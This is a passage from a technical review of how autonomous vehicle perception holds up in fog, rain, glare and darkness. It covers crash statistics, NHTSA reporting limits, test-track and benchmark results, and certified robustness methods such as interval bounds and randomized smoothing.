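| ADS (*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*) | 1,477 | 35% | Not given | 3.7% (rain) |
| Waymo, driverless (Teoh and colleagues) | 64 | 41% | Counted as light | 3.1% (wet road) |
| Human drivers, same areas as Waymo (Teoh and colleagues) | 901,525 | 27% | Counted as light | 4.9% (wet road) |

Waymo's 3.1% represents two crashes on wet roads. If 5% of its miles were on wet roads, two crashes would be a rate of 0.8 per million miles, well below its average. If only 1% were, the rate would be 4 per million, three times its average and about the same as the overall human rate. Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by light or weather and warn against reading these percentages as relative risks. Their figures also can't be used to confirm or refute the California result, because they count dawn and dusk as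 light.

Of Waymo's crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. A good explanation is that Waymo's fleet does an unusually large share of its driving late at night and in dense areas, where human drivers also crash more often, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They used traffic-volume data to estimate how much people drive at different hours. Between midnight and 4 a.m., the human crash rate on surface streets was at least twice the average, and on weekends up to six times the average.

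In 127 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had at the same places and times. The cars' rates of injury and air-bag crashes were significantly lower in every time slot the researchers examined. Waymo employees wrote the study, but Waymo (2026) says its two studies on time and location passed peer review and will appear in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

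This is the best published evidence on darkness, because it is dark between midnight and 4 a.m. all year in the areas studied. It applies mainly to city streets, most of which have street lights. Of the 1,477 crashes, *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* counts 499 in the dark on lit roads and only 18 on unlit ones.

Crash rates for a whole time slot reveal little about dusk, because dusk takes up only a small part of the slot and its timing changes with the seasons. Suppose dusk fills half an hour of a four-hour slot with steady traffic, and a fleet's crash rate is five times the human rate at dusk and one-fifth of the human rate the rest of the time. Over the whole slot, the fleet would still have 20% fewer crashes than human drivers.

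Waymo's other peer-reviewed comparison also leaves out weather. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorted the crashes from 56.7 million miles into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections, but did not separate them by visibility. By June 2026 Waymo had reached about 271 million driverless miles, 89% of them in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix, where most days are dry and snow is very rare. Waymo also suspends service in the worst storms, so its crash record doesn't cover them.

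These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do in ordinary city driving, including at night. Whether the advantage holds in fog or low sun is unknown, but the company could probably find out. If 0.5% of its miles were in fog, that would be about 1.4 million miles. At their average rates, human drivers would have five or six reportable crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars one or two. Such small numbers wouldn't be enough on their own to show whether the advantage holds, but they would show whether Waymo's record in fog was very bad.

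### What the federal crash reports can show

Most of these studies rely on reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order. NHTSA uses the order to spot defects early, and a single report can be enough for that. The reports may therefore be a poor basis for counting crashes in fog, even though the forms have fields for weather, lighting and road surface.

The reports are much less suitable for statistics. They don't include mileage, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating them as representative of all crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data may learn of a crash within minutes, while one without such data may never hear of it unless the owner calls. The second manufacturer's cars then appear safer. Reporting can have serious gaps even when cars transmit data, as Tesla's incomplete count of FSD crashes in poor visibility showed.

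The data a car transmits may also leave out the weather. NHTSA notes that a company may learn from it that an air bag went off but not what condition the road surface was in. The company must send an update if it learns more, but it doesn't have to investigate. For a crash in fog, the written account and the field for the operational design domain are two of the most useful entries, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold both from the public, as Tesla does.

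Even a public written account can leave out something important. Jang used a language model to judge from these accounts which crashes would normally be reported to the police. Of 512 crashes in which another field of the record named a police agency, the model classed 240 as too minor to report. The accounts of 237 of those crashes never mentioned the police. An account that doesn't mention fog is therefore weak evidence that the air was clear.

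Another difficulty is that most ADS crashes have little to do with what the vehicle perceived. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. The automated vehicle was standing still in 429 of them and was the striking vehicle in only 68. A tally of all ADS crashes by weather therefore mostly records the weather in which other road users run into robotaxis. A researcher studying perception would have to start with the crashes in which the automated vehicle hit something, but there are few of those, and even fewer in fog.

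Crash severity is also hard to compare. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated vehicle was usually stationary. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Robotaxis are also often empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

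The June 2025 amendment makes trends harder to follow. Companies previously had to report every ADS crash, but they can now leave out minor ones in which another vehicle hit the automated one. Suppose robotaxis are in 100 crashes. In 20 of them the robotaxi hits something, and in the other 80 another vehicle hits the robotaxi, causing only minor damage in 60 cases. If companies leave out those 60, the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi hit something rises from 20% to 50%, even though the cars drive the same way as before.

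Under the amendment, towing alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. If a driver using a Level 2 system runs into a ditch in fog but is unhurt, and no air bag deploys, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash. This is unfortunate because Level 2 systems drive in far more kinds of weather than robotaxis do. The order was due to expire in April 2026, according to Mondaq, but NHTSA has asked to extend it for three years.

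Other sources on Level 2 crashes are even weaker. *SAVeD* (2025) is a collection of crash and near-miss videos that drivers posted on social media. Most of the incidents happened in clear weather and daylight, but the car with driver assistance was more often at fault in rain, in snow and on unlit roads at night. Perception failures could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that people drive worse in such conditions. Nobody knows which crashes drivers chose not to post.

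Better mileage data would fix much of this. Teoh and colleagues recommend that operators report their mileage by month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. Those reports would still not separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in clear weather. Mileage logged by hour and neighbourhood would come much closer, because anyone could match it to weather records and the position of the sun.

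### Rain, darkness and fog on a test track

On a test track, engineers can choose the conditions and repeat them, so they don't have to drive long distances to encounter each one. But the results cover only a few cars in a few situations.

In 2021 AAA, the US motoring organisation, tested automatic emergency braking and lane keeping in simulated rain. Its engineers mounted a nozzle that sprayed water over the windscreen while the car drove towards a stationary dummy vehicle. The cars hit the dummy in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% of runs at 35 mph. In the lane-keeping test, they crossed the lane markings in 69% of runs. Dirt and dead insects on the glass made little difference.

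The increase with speed is consistent with water on the glass delaying detection, since a faster car needs more distance to stop. The test wetted the glass but did not reproduce the haze of heavy rain, spray from other vehicles or the longer stopping distance on a wet road. Real rain could therefore be worse, although it would have little effect on radar. The cars are now about six years old, so the results do not measure current systems.

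In January 2025, IIHS published a test of three small SUVs from the 2023 model year, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 mph towards a dummy of an adult crossing the road at night. The researchers dressed the dummy in black, in a reflective jacket or in clothes with reflective strips like those road workers wear, and varied the street lighting. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda hit it in 88%, and the Subaru hit it once.

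The strips, which make a person easier for a human driver to notice, could worsen the performance of the Honda and the Mazda. The reason may be that a camera records bright bands in the dark that look unlike the pedestrians in the training data, which would make this an interpretation failure. The Subaru's system relies on a pair of cameras, so its result shows that the problem is not inherent in cameras. But three models tested at one speed with a dummy can't show how common the problem is, and emergency braking is a simpler system than an ADS.

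The best-known recent test in fog appeared in a YouTube video. In March 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer who makes popular science videos, drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot towards a child-sized dummy. The car stopped when bright lights shone towards it but hit the dummy in artificial fog and under a heavy artificial downpour. A car with a lidar made by Luminar stopped each time. Fog badly weakens a laser pulse, but over a short distance enough of the pulse can survive the round trip for the lidar to detect an obstacle.

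The video shows that a camera-based car can fail to stop in fog, which nobody seriously disputed, but it includes too few runs to show how often this happens. Luminar had a commercial interest in the result. Rober tested Autopilot, not the FSD software that NHTSA is investigating. The floodlight was also a poor substitute for a low sun, which is far brighter and can be directly behind the obstacle for as long as the road points towards it.

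## Laboratory benchmarks with artificial and real bad weather

Researchers compare many detectors in the same fog by testing them on recorded images and laser scans instead of on a test track, and they usually add the fog by computer. These benchmarks measure perception much more precisely than crash reports do. But most evaluate only the detector's output, so they don't show whether a car would have crashed.

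### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption benchmark starts with clean recordings in which people have already marked the objects. Its makers simulate fog, blur, electronic noise and other changes at several strengths, then run the same detectors on the clean and altered data. The score is based on how much accuracy the detectors lose. Because both versions show the same scenes, the loss comes from the simulated change rather than from busier streets or different objects.

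Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, established the method with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

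CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The corruption error is E divided by A, where E is the error rate of the network under test and A is AlexNet's. Dividing by A makes results for an easy corruption, such as a change in brightness, comparable with those for a hard one, such as fog. From AlexNet to the newer ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the average corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%. The corruptions added about as many extra errors for ResNet-50 as for AlexNet, so nearly all of this gain came from better recognition in general.

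A benchmark score for simulated bad weather is an average over the images tested, so a model that scores well can still fail on the next image. The score also depends on how realistic the simulation is. ImageNet-C adds fog as a random cloud pattern that doesn't vary with distance, whereas real fog hides a distant truck more than a near one.

### Cameras and lidar in simulated weather

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions, each at five severities, and added them to three public driving datasets to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The corruptions include four kinds of weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight) as well as faulty sensors, motion, distorted objects and misaligned sensors. The researchers then tested 24 detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around objects.

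One benchmark simulates rain, snow and fog for lidar with physical models of how particles affect the laser pulses. The fog's attenuation coefficient ranges from 0.005 to 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to visibility of 600 down to 50 metres at the 5% threshold. For cameras, the benchmark uses image-editing software with five preset fog strengths and lays a grey film over the picture. The presets are not matched to the attenuation coefficient, so the camera and lidar data may represent fog of different thickness. To imitate strong sunlight, the benchmark adds errors of about 2 metres to between 1% and 5% of the lidar points and paints a sun into the camera image.

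The table shows the most accurate detector of each type on nuScenes-C, and the most accurate lidar-only and combined detectors on KITTI-C. All scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and adds fewer false ones. The nuScenes-C scores cover ten types of object. The KITTI-C scores cover only cars and use a stricter test of whether a box is in the right place, so scores cannot be compared across the two benchmarks. Each weather score is an average over the five severities.

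| Condition | nuScenes-C, cameras (BEVFormer) | nuScenes-C, lidar (CenterPoint) | nuScenes-C, both (BEVFusion) | KITTI-C, lidar (PV-RCNN) | KITTI-C, both (Focals Conv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 79.5 | 44.6 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 51.6 | 41.3 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 34.8 |

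On nuScenes-C, the camera-only detector lost 86% of its score in snow and 40% in rain, while the lidar-only detector lost about 6% in each. Fog was the only weather that substantially lowered the lidar detector's score, by 26%, and it lowered the camera detector's score by 21%.

The sunlight scores are less believable. BEVFormer's score did not fall in simulated glare, but the largest painted sun covers at most about 1% of a nuScenes photograph and is unlikely to reproduce the loss of contrast that saturation and lens flare cause in a real camera. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the kind of glare that NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's cars.

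Some of the pedestrian scores are also doubtful. In a supplement, Dong (2023) reports that PV-RCNN scored 54.5 for pedestrians on the original KITTI data and 0.7 in fog, although its score for cars fell by only about 5 points. Since 0.7 is an average over five severities, the score in the lightest fog can't have been higher than about 3.4. Visibility in that fog is 600 metres, so about 82% of a laser pulse would survive the round trip to a pedestrian 20 metres away, and a real lidar should still detect that pedestrian easily. The collapse may come from how the simulation scatters points, which could make a small object unrecognisable but not a car. The low pedestrian score is therefore weak evidence that lidar can't detect people in light fog.

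### What a second sensor adds

The two benchmarks give different results on whether combining sensors helps in fog. On nuScenes-C, the combined detector scored about 10 points higher than lidar alone in fog, but it already led by 9 points on the original data. On KITTI-C, the combined detector was slightly ahead of lidar alone on the original data but 35 points behind it in fog.

Dong and colleagues explain that a combined detector suffers from the corruption of both inputs. If training on clear pictures taught it to rely on the camera, it will keep doing so when the picture is grey. Adding a sensor can therefore make a car perform worse in fog if the software can't tell which sensor is reliable. Dong and colleagues also suggest that detectors did better on nuScenes-C because the nuScenes training data already includes bad weather such as rain.

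Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, built a network that combines a camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera. The gated camera sends out infrared flashes and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, so it records less of the fog in between. The network weights each sensor by the entropy of its data, a measure of how much the readings vary, so a patch of uniform grey contributes little. Entropy is an imperfect guide to how useful the data are, because electronic noise also varies a great deal.

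The researchers trained the network only on clear weather and tested it on real fog and snow. In difficult scenes, it beat earlier methods of combining sensors by more than 8 percentage points of average precision. It also beat them in clear weather, so better handling of fog can't explain all of the gain. They also found that when one sensor degrades more than the others, networks that process each sensor's data separately and combine the results late can do worse than a network that uses a single sensor.

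Research since then has concentrated on making detectors adapt. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on clean nuScenes data and changes how it combines the sensors when one or both are corrupted. It had the best results in that comparison for every type of corruption. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) instead proposes repairing the sensor data before detection.

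Radar is an obvious addition to cameras and lidar because fog barely affects it. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) argues for adding it because cameras can't fully compensate once weather has badly damaged the lidar data. But a simulated test can easily exaggerate the benefit. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with three densities of fog, degrades the camera and lidar data but deliberately leaves the radar data unchanged. Any advantage for radar on this dataset comes partly from assuming that the weather doesn't affect it. That is reasonable for fog, but measuring the size of the gain requires real recordings.

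The tests have changed less than the detectors. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a newer set of corruptions for combined detectors, but also applies them to nuScenes. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (September 2026) still used the 27 corruptions from 2023. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that systematic tests of established combined detectors remained limited. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports similarly limited testing of modern detectors in general. A higher score on KITTI-C or nuScenes-C may therefore mean only that a detector performs better on these particular simulations.

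### From simulated fog to real fog

Researchers simulate fog because real fog is rare. According to Bijelic and colleagues, thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical driving in North America, so a fleet would have to drive 10,000 hours to record one hour of it. They drove 10,000 kilometres in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December. From these drives they labelled about 1,000 frames in dense fog, with visibility below 100 metres, 1,000 in lighter fog and 4,000 in rain or snow.

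They also tested the sensors in a fog chamber with visibility of 30 to 50 metres. The fog cut the lidar's range to about 25 metres, which would limit a car relying on lidar alone to the 28 mph calculated earlier.

Some of the range that lidar loses in fog may be recoverable, because the loss may come partly from how the sensor processes the returning light. A conventional lidar looks for peaks in that light and discards the rest of the signal. *Fog-FWL* (2026) kept the full signal and found that in dense fog, conventional processing discards most of the returns from objects. The recordings cover only artificial fog and nearby vehicles, and *Fog-FWL* does not yet include object detection results.

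For cameras, the best-known real recordings are in Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), *ACDC*, which has 4,006 photographs from Switzerland, divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Each comes with a photograph of the same place in clear daylight, which annotators used to label things they could not make out in the bad-weather picture. They spent an average of 3.3 hours on each image.

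The task is segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, person or another class. The score for a class is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area. A network trained on clear-weather street scenes averaged 38 out of 100 on ACDC. It scored 71 for cars, 43 for people and 22 for riders. Methods for adapting a network without labelled pictures of bad weather often failed. ADVENT lowered the average to 33, although FDA raised it to 46.

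ACDC has a second task, in which a network must give its confidence for each pixel. The network scores better if it reports low confidence in regions that the annotators could not make out. This comes close to testing whether a network can detect that its input is degraded, which ordinary accuracy scores do not measure.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used ACDC to check whether performance in simulated weather predicts performance in real weather. They measured the correlation between scores on simulated corruptions and scores on ACDC for many segmentation networks trained on clear street scenes. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated scores predict the real ones perfectly, and 0 would mean the two have no linear relationship.

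| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A network that withstands simulated fog does not reliably withstand real fog. The correlation between simulated-fog and real-fog scores was 0.35, so the simulated scores account for only about 12% of the variation in networks' real-fog scores. Simulated frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did.

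Agnihotri and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding from the overall correlation of 0.76 that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. The correlation does not support so strong a conclusion, because they correlated the scores themselves rather than the accuracy lost, and a generally better network will tend to score higher on both tests even if the simulation is poor. However, they tested ImageNet-C fog. Fog simulated from distances might do better, and detectors might behave differently from segmentation networks.

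Simulated rain can also be too harsh. Dong compares detector scores in simulated rain with scores in real rain from the nuScenes data. The camera-only detector BEVFormer scored 44 in real rain and 41 in sunny scenes, but only 25 in simulated rain. The simulation was much closer for the lidar detector CenterPoint, which scored 54 in real rain and 56 in simulated rain. Dong argues that the comparison supports the benchmark because the detectors ranked in much the same order in real and simulated rain.

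Real recordings also have a weakness because the scenes differ as well as the weather. CenterPoint's score fell from 57 by day to 31 at night, even though lidar supplies its own light. The night scenes probably contain a different mix of objects, or objects that are harder to detect. ACDC's paired photographs reduce this problem, but the traffic still changes between drives.

Artificial fog is more useful for training than for final tests. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) simulated fog for cameras and lidar together. Detectors trained on a mixture of fog densities did about as well as detectors trained on a single density with a third more data. The researchers recommend training a detector on simulated fog first, then on a smaller set of real foggy images.

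### Unfamiliar objects

Weather benchmarks use familiar objects, and tests with unfamiliar objects usually take place in good conditions. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has one set of 100 street images from the internet, in which anything outside the usual classes counts as an anomaly, and another set with obstacles on the road. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the obstacle images come from Germany and Switzerland and show daytime scenes in clear weather. Results on these images therefore can't show how well a network would detect an unfamiliar object, such as a lost exhaust pipe, in fog.

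In these tests, the network gives every pixel a score for how unusual it looks. Researchers report two numbers. The first summarises how precisely the network picks out unusual pixels across all cut-off scores. The second is the share of ordinary pixels that the network wrongly flags at the cut-off where it finds 95% of the unusual ones. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still compares methods using these numbers. It also separates methods trained with examples of odd objects from those trained without them, which matters because an object that resembles those examples is no longer truly unfamiliar.

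A manufacturer cannot judge from either number whether the detector is good enough for a car. A network that wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 picture flags about 20,000 of them. They would be easy to filter out if they were scattered over the picture, but together they would form a patch 144 pixels wide that could look like an obstacle. Counting pixels also favours large, close objects. The same cow covers a hundred times as many pixels at 10 metres as at 100, so a network can find 95% of the unusual pixels and still miss every distant animal.

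A more useful target is the number of false alarms per kilometre. Suppose a car is allowed to brake needlessly once in 1,000 kilometres. At 50 km/h, it covers that distance in 20 hours, and a system that checks ten images a second processes 720,000 images. Only one of them may lead to a false alarm. To reduce false alarms, the system could brake only after flagging the same object in three successive images. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a patch of tar that looks like an obstacle in one image will usually look like one in the next. With independent errors in 1% of images, three in a row would occur about once in a million. Waiting for the third image also delays braking by about 0.2 seconds.

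*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) follows the same reasoning and treats obstacle segmentation as a video problem. It adapts SAM 2, a general network for outlining objects in images and video. Such networks are trained on far more varied images than street scenes, so they may recognise that something is an object without having a label for it.

*CODA* (2022), the best-known test on real driving scenes, contains 1,500 scenes with an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets missed most of these objects, with an average recall of at most 12.8%. This was partly to be expected, since these detectors learned to report only a fixed list of classes. A detector designed to find unknown objects was also unreliable, which is more worrying. These results are four years old, and all the detectors relied on cameras.

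A lidar can detect an obstacle without recognising it, so it may do better. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists a newer three-dimensional dataset, *Spotting the Unexpected*, that can be used to test this.

### Does lower accuracy predict crashes?

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) first measured the effect of 72 corruptions, some of them from Dong and colleagues' benchmark, on recorded data. They then added the corruptions that their computer could produce fast enough to a Volkswagen Passat's sensor data while the car drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. This test was closed-loop, meaning that each steering error changed what the sensors recorded next.

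The car used two driving systems in separate tests. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other used lidar to detect obstacles and planned a path around them. The street had curves and no lane markings, and parked cars stuck out into the lane.

Accuracy on recorded data predicted failures only moderately. The agreement between the ranking of corruptions by error on recorded data and their ranking by failure rate was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the camera system's five worst cases on recorded data was among its five worst on the road.

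Detection accuracy and driving performance can diverge widely, as two lidar corruptions show. Simulated rain left an average of 91% of detections intact, but the car failed at all three strengths of rain. Randomly removing laser points left only 74% intact, yet the car completed the route even at the highest strength. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles sometimes went undetected for a few frames at a time, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. Average accuracy doesn't show whether missed frames are consecutive. A detector that misses a parked car in every tenth frame scores the same as one that misses it for a whole second out of ten, but at 20 km/h the car travels 5.6 metres in that second.

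Simulated lidar fog led to a collision at every strength. The researchers used a simplified fog simulation because the physical models were two or three times too slow for the car. Simulating fog for the camera was also too slow, so the camera system never drove in fog.

Other tests suggest that offline error is more informative when the scenes are varied. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five driving networks on recorded drives and in a simulator. The network whose planned paths were furthest from the human driver's on the recorded drives also drove worst in the simulator, and two that did well on the recorded drives also did well in the simulator. Five networks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the comparison did not involve weather.

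Lambertenghi and colleagues also drove the camera system in real-world bad conditions, three times in each. They compared the original network with one they had retrained on a mixture of clean and corrupted images.

| Real condition | Completed runs, original network | Completed runs, retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
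| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

All three of the original network's runs in glare ended in a collision, two of them within the first 14% of the route. It also failed every run with real raindrops, although it had handled simulated raindrops at the highest strength on a shorter part of the same street. The simulated raindrops were too mild, whereas the simulated rain in nuScenes-C was too harsh on the cameras.

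The improvement from retraining is striking, especially since the simulated corruptions did not closely match the real ones. Dong and colleagues found that extra training variations hardly helped their detectors, but they had mixed and cut up the training data rather than adding simulated weather. However, the Passat result comes from one small network, tested on the street where it was trained. The network controlled only the steering, so it could not slow the car in blinding sun, and none of the runs took place in real fog.

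## What a certificate against small pixel changes covers

A certificate is a mathematical proof that covers infinitely many inputs at once, while benchmarks and test drives cover only a limited number. Most research on certified perception proves that sufficiently small changes to the pixels cannot alter the network's output. This work began as a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed enough to make a network fail but too little for a person to notice.

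### The guarantee

Suppose a network f gives a label to a picture x, whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A certificate at x with radius ε guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε

The pictures x′ that satisfy the condition make up the ℓp ball around x, where p determines how to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, all the values may change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, or about 3% of the full range.

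The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 1, spread evenly over them, moves each value by 1/388, which is less than one step.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a network can be robust even if no one can prove it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) give an example in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained a network on attacked pictures until it withstood a strong set of attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on 72% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A leading verification program then failed to prove robustness for any of the first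 ten pictures within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

Deciding exactly whether a common type of network is robust at a given picture is NP-complete, and every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. Practical methods therefore compute a radius that is safe but often smaller than the true one.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range it could take and carries the ranges through the network. Take an invented network that looks at two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and reports an obstacle if its score s is above zero. It has two neurons:

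h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

For this picture, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.3, so the network reports an obstacle. If each pixel may change by up to 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. The lowest score the ranges allow is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂ minus 0.5.

| ε | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lowest score from the ranges | True lowest score |
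|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.05 the lowest score is above zero, which proves that the network will still report the obstacle. At ε = 0.1 the proof fails, although the network is still robust. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.5 and the highest h₂ requires it to be 0.7, but one pixel cannot have both values. Interval bounds allow this impossible combination because they are computed separately for each neuron.

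*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives the rule for larger networks. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, the rule multiplies the centre of the input range by W and its half-width by the absolute values of W. The excess width grows from layer to layer, so researchers have to train a network specifically to keep its ranges narrow. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks. Melis and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute this to a training objective that is harder to optimise. The best recent methods combine interval bounds with training on attacked pictures, then use a slower, more exact program for the final proof.

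### Limiting the slope or adding noise

A second method limits how fast the network's scores can change. If the scores never change by more than L times the ℓ2 change in the picture, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. The certified radius is then the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. With a gap of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.35.

Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, but only if L, the bound on the network's slope, is known and small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, yet a change of about 0.07 closed it. The network with a limited slope had a certified radius of about 0.24. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters, using layers that preserve the distance between inputs.

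Randomized smoothing, by contrast, works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up, the certified ℓ2 radius is

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it rises to 1.16.

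The probabilities have to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius at that confidence can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera this way would take three million runs of the network per second.

Strong noise also makes the picture hard to classify. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the cleaned pictures differ more from the originals as the noise increases, so the classifier receives inputs unlike its training data. The paper proposes training the classifier on the cleaned pictures that are hardest for it to classify.

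Software can also compute a certificate incorrectly, even when the proof behind it is sound. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, but attacks within the certified radius caused failures on more than the remaining 1.58%. A common method of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large.

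### From labels to boxes and driving decisions

An object detector outputs box coordinates as well as labels. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) adapted smoothing to detectors by treating detection as the prediction of numbers and taking the median of the predictions across the noisy copies. An average would not work well, because a few wild predictions can move it a long way.

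The certificate guarantees a range for each coordinate. For any picture within an ℓ2 distance ε of the original, the median lies between two percentiles of the original's noisy predictions, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). If ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If they place the left edge of a truck at pixel columns 412 and 418, no change within the radius can move the median edge outside that range. The guarantee is useful only if the detector finds the truck in most of the noisy copies.

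The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is a standard framework for attacks on a policy, meaning software that chooses actions. An attacker alters what the policy observes, and the policy chooses its action from that altered observation, but the action takes effect in the real, unaltered situation. CROP ("certifying robust policies") applies smoothing to this problem. It certifies a radius within which changes to the observation leave the chosen action the same, and it can also give a lower bound on the total reward over a run.

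If a policy chooses among a few fixed actions and each choice is certified, an attack within the certified radius leaves the whole drive unchanged. Steering is continuous, so a certificate may only guarantee that the angle stays within a range, and small deviations can build up over time.

### The best certified results

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. The table shows leading results for methods whose proofs don't rely on random sampling.

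| Pictures | Norm and radius | Method | Correct without changes | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 35.8% |
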